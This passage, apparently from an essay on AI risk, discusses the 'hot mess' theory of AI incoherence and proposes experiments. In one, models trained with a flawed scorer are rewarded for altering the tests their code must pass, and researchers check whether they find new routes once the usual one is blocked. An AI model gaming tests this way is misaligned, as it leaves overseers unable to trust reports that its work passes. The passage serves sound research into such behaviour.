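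Sohl-Dickstein accepts that the relation with intelligence is complex, and relies more on the relation with task length, which he calls extremely robust. After the criticism, the researchers edited their summary to clarify that they measure only the share of error due to variance. They also acknowledge that their method needs tasks with a known right answer, which limits what it can show about hidden or open-ended goals. Sohl-Dickstein still expects trends measured in today's models to predict the errors of much more capable ones better than thought experiments do. These trends are useful evidence about exam questions and software repairs, but the dispute is about goals, which the experiments did not vary.

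### Testing the pursuit of a wrong goal

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to give models a wrong goal and measure how much progress they make towards it. They could train models of several sizes to fix software in an isolated computer system, using a flawed scoring method that rewards a model for altering the tests its code has to pass. They would then block the usual way of altering the tests and see whether the models look for another. They should count progress towards the wrong goal by any route, so that a model that tries something different each time is not judged harmless.

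If the hot mess theory is right, larger models should make little extra progress on long tasks because their actions would work against each other. If selective search is enough for strong results, progress should increase with model size and computing time, even when the model's route varies between attempts. A weak pseudo-agent of the kind Grace describes would alter the tests in the way it had learned and stop when that no longer worked. Repeating the experiment with different instructions and tasks would show whether the goal persists outside the setting where the model learned it.

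The comparison with humans needs a separate test, in which researchers give people a clear goal and many options, then make each option quicker and easier to examine. If people came close to the best result once searching took almost no effort, their usual failure to maximize would mostly reflect limits that machines may not share. If they still fell well short because they kept changing what they wanted, there would be more reason to expect the same of AI.
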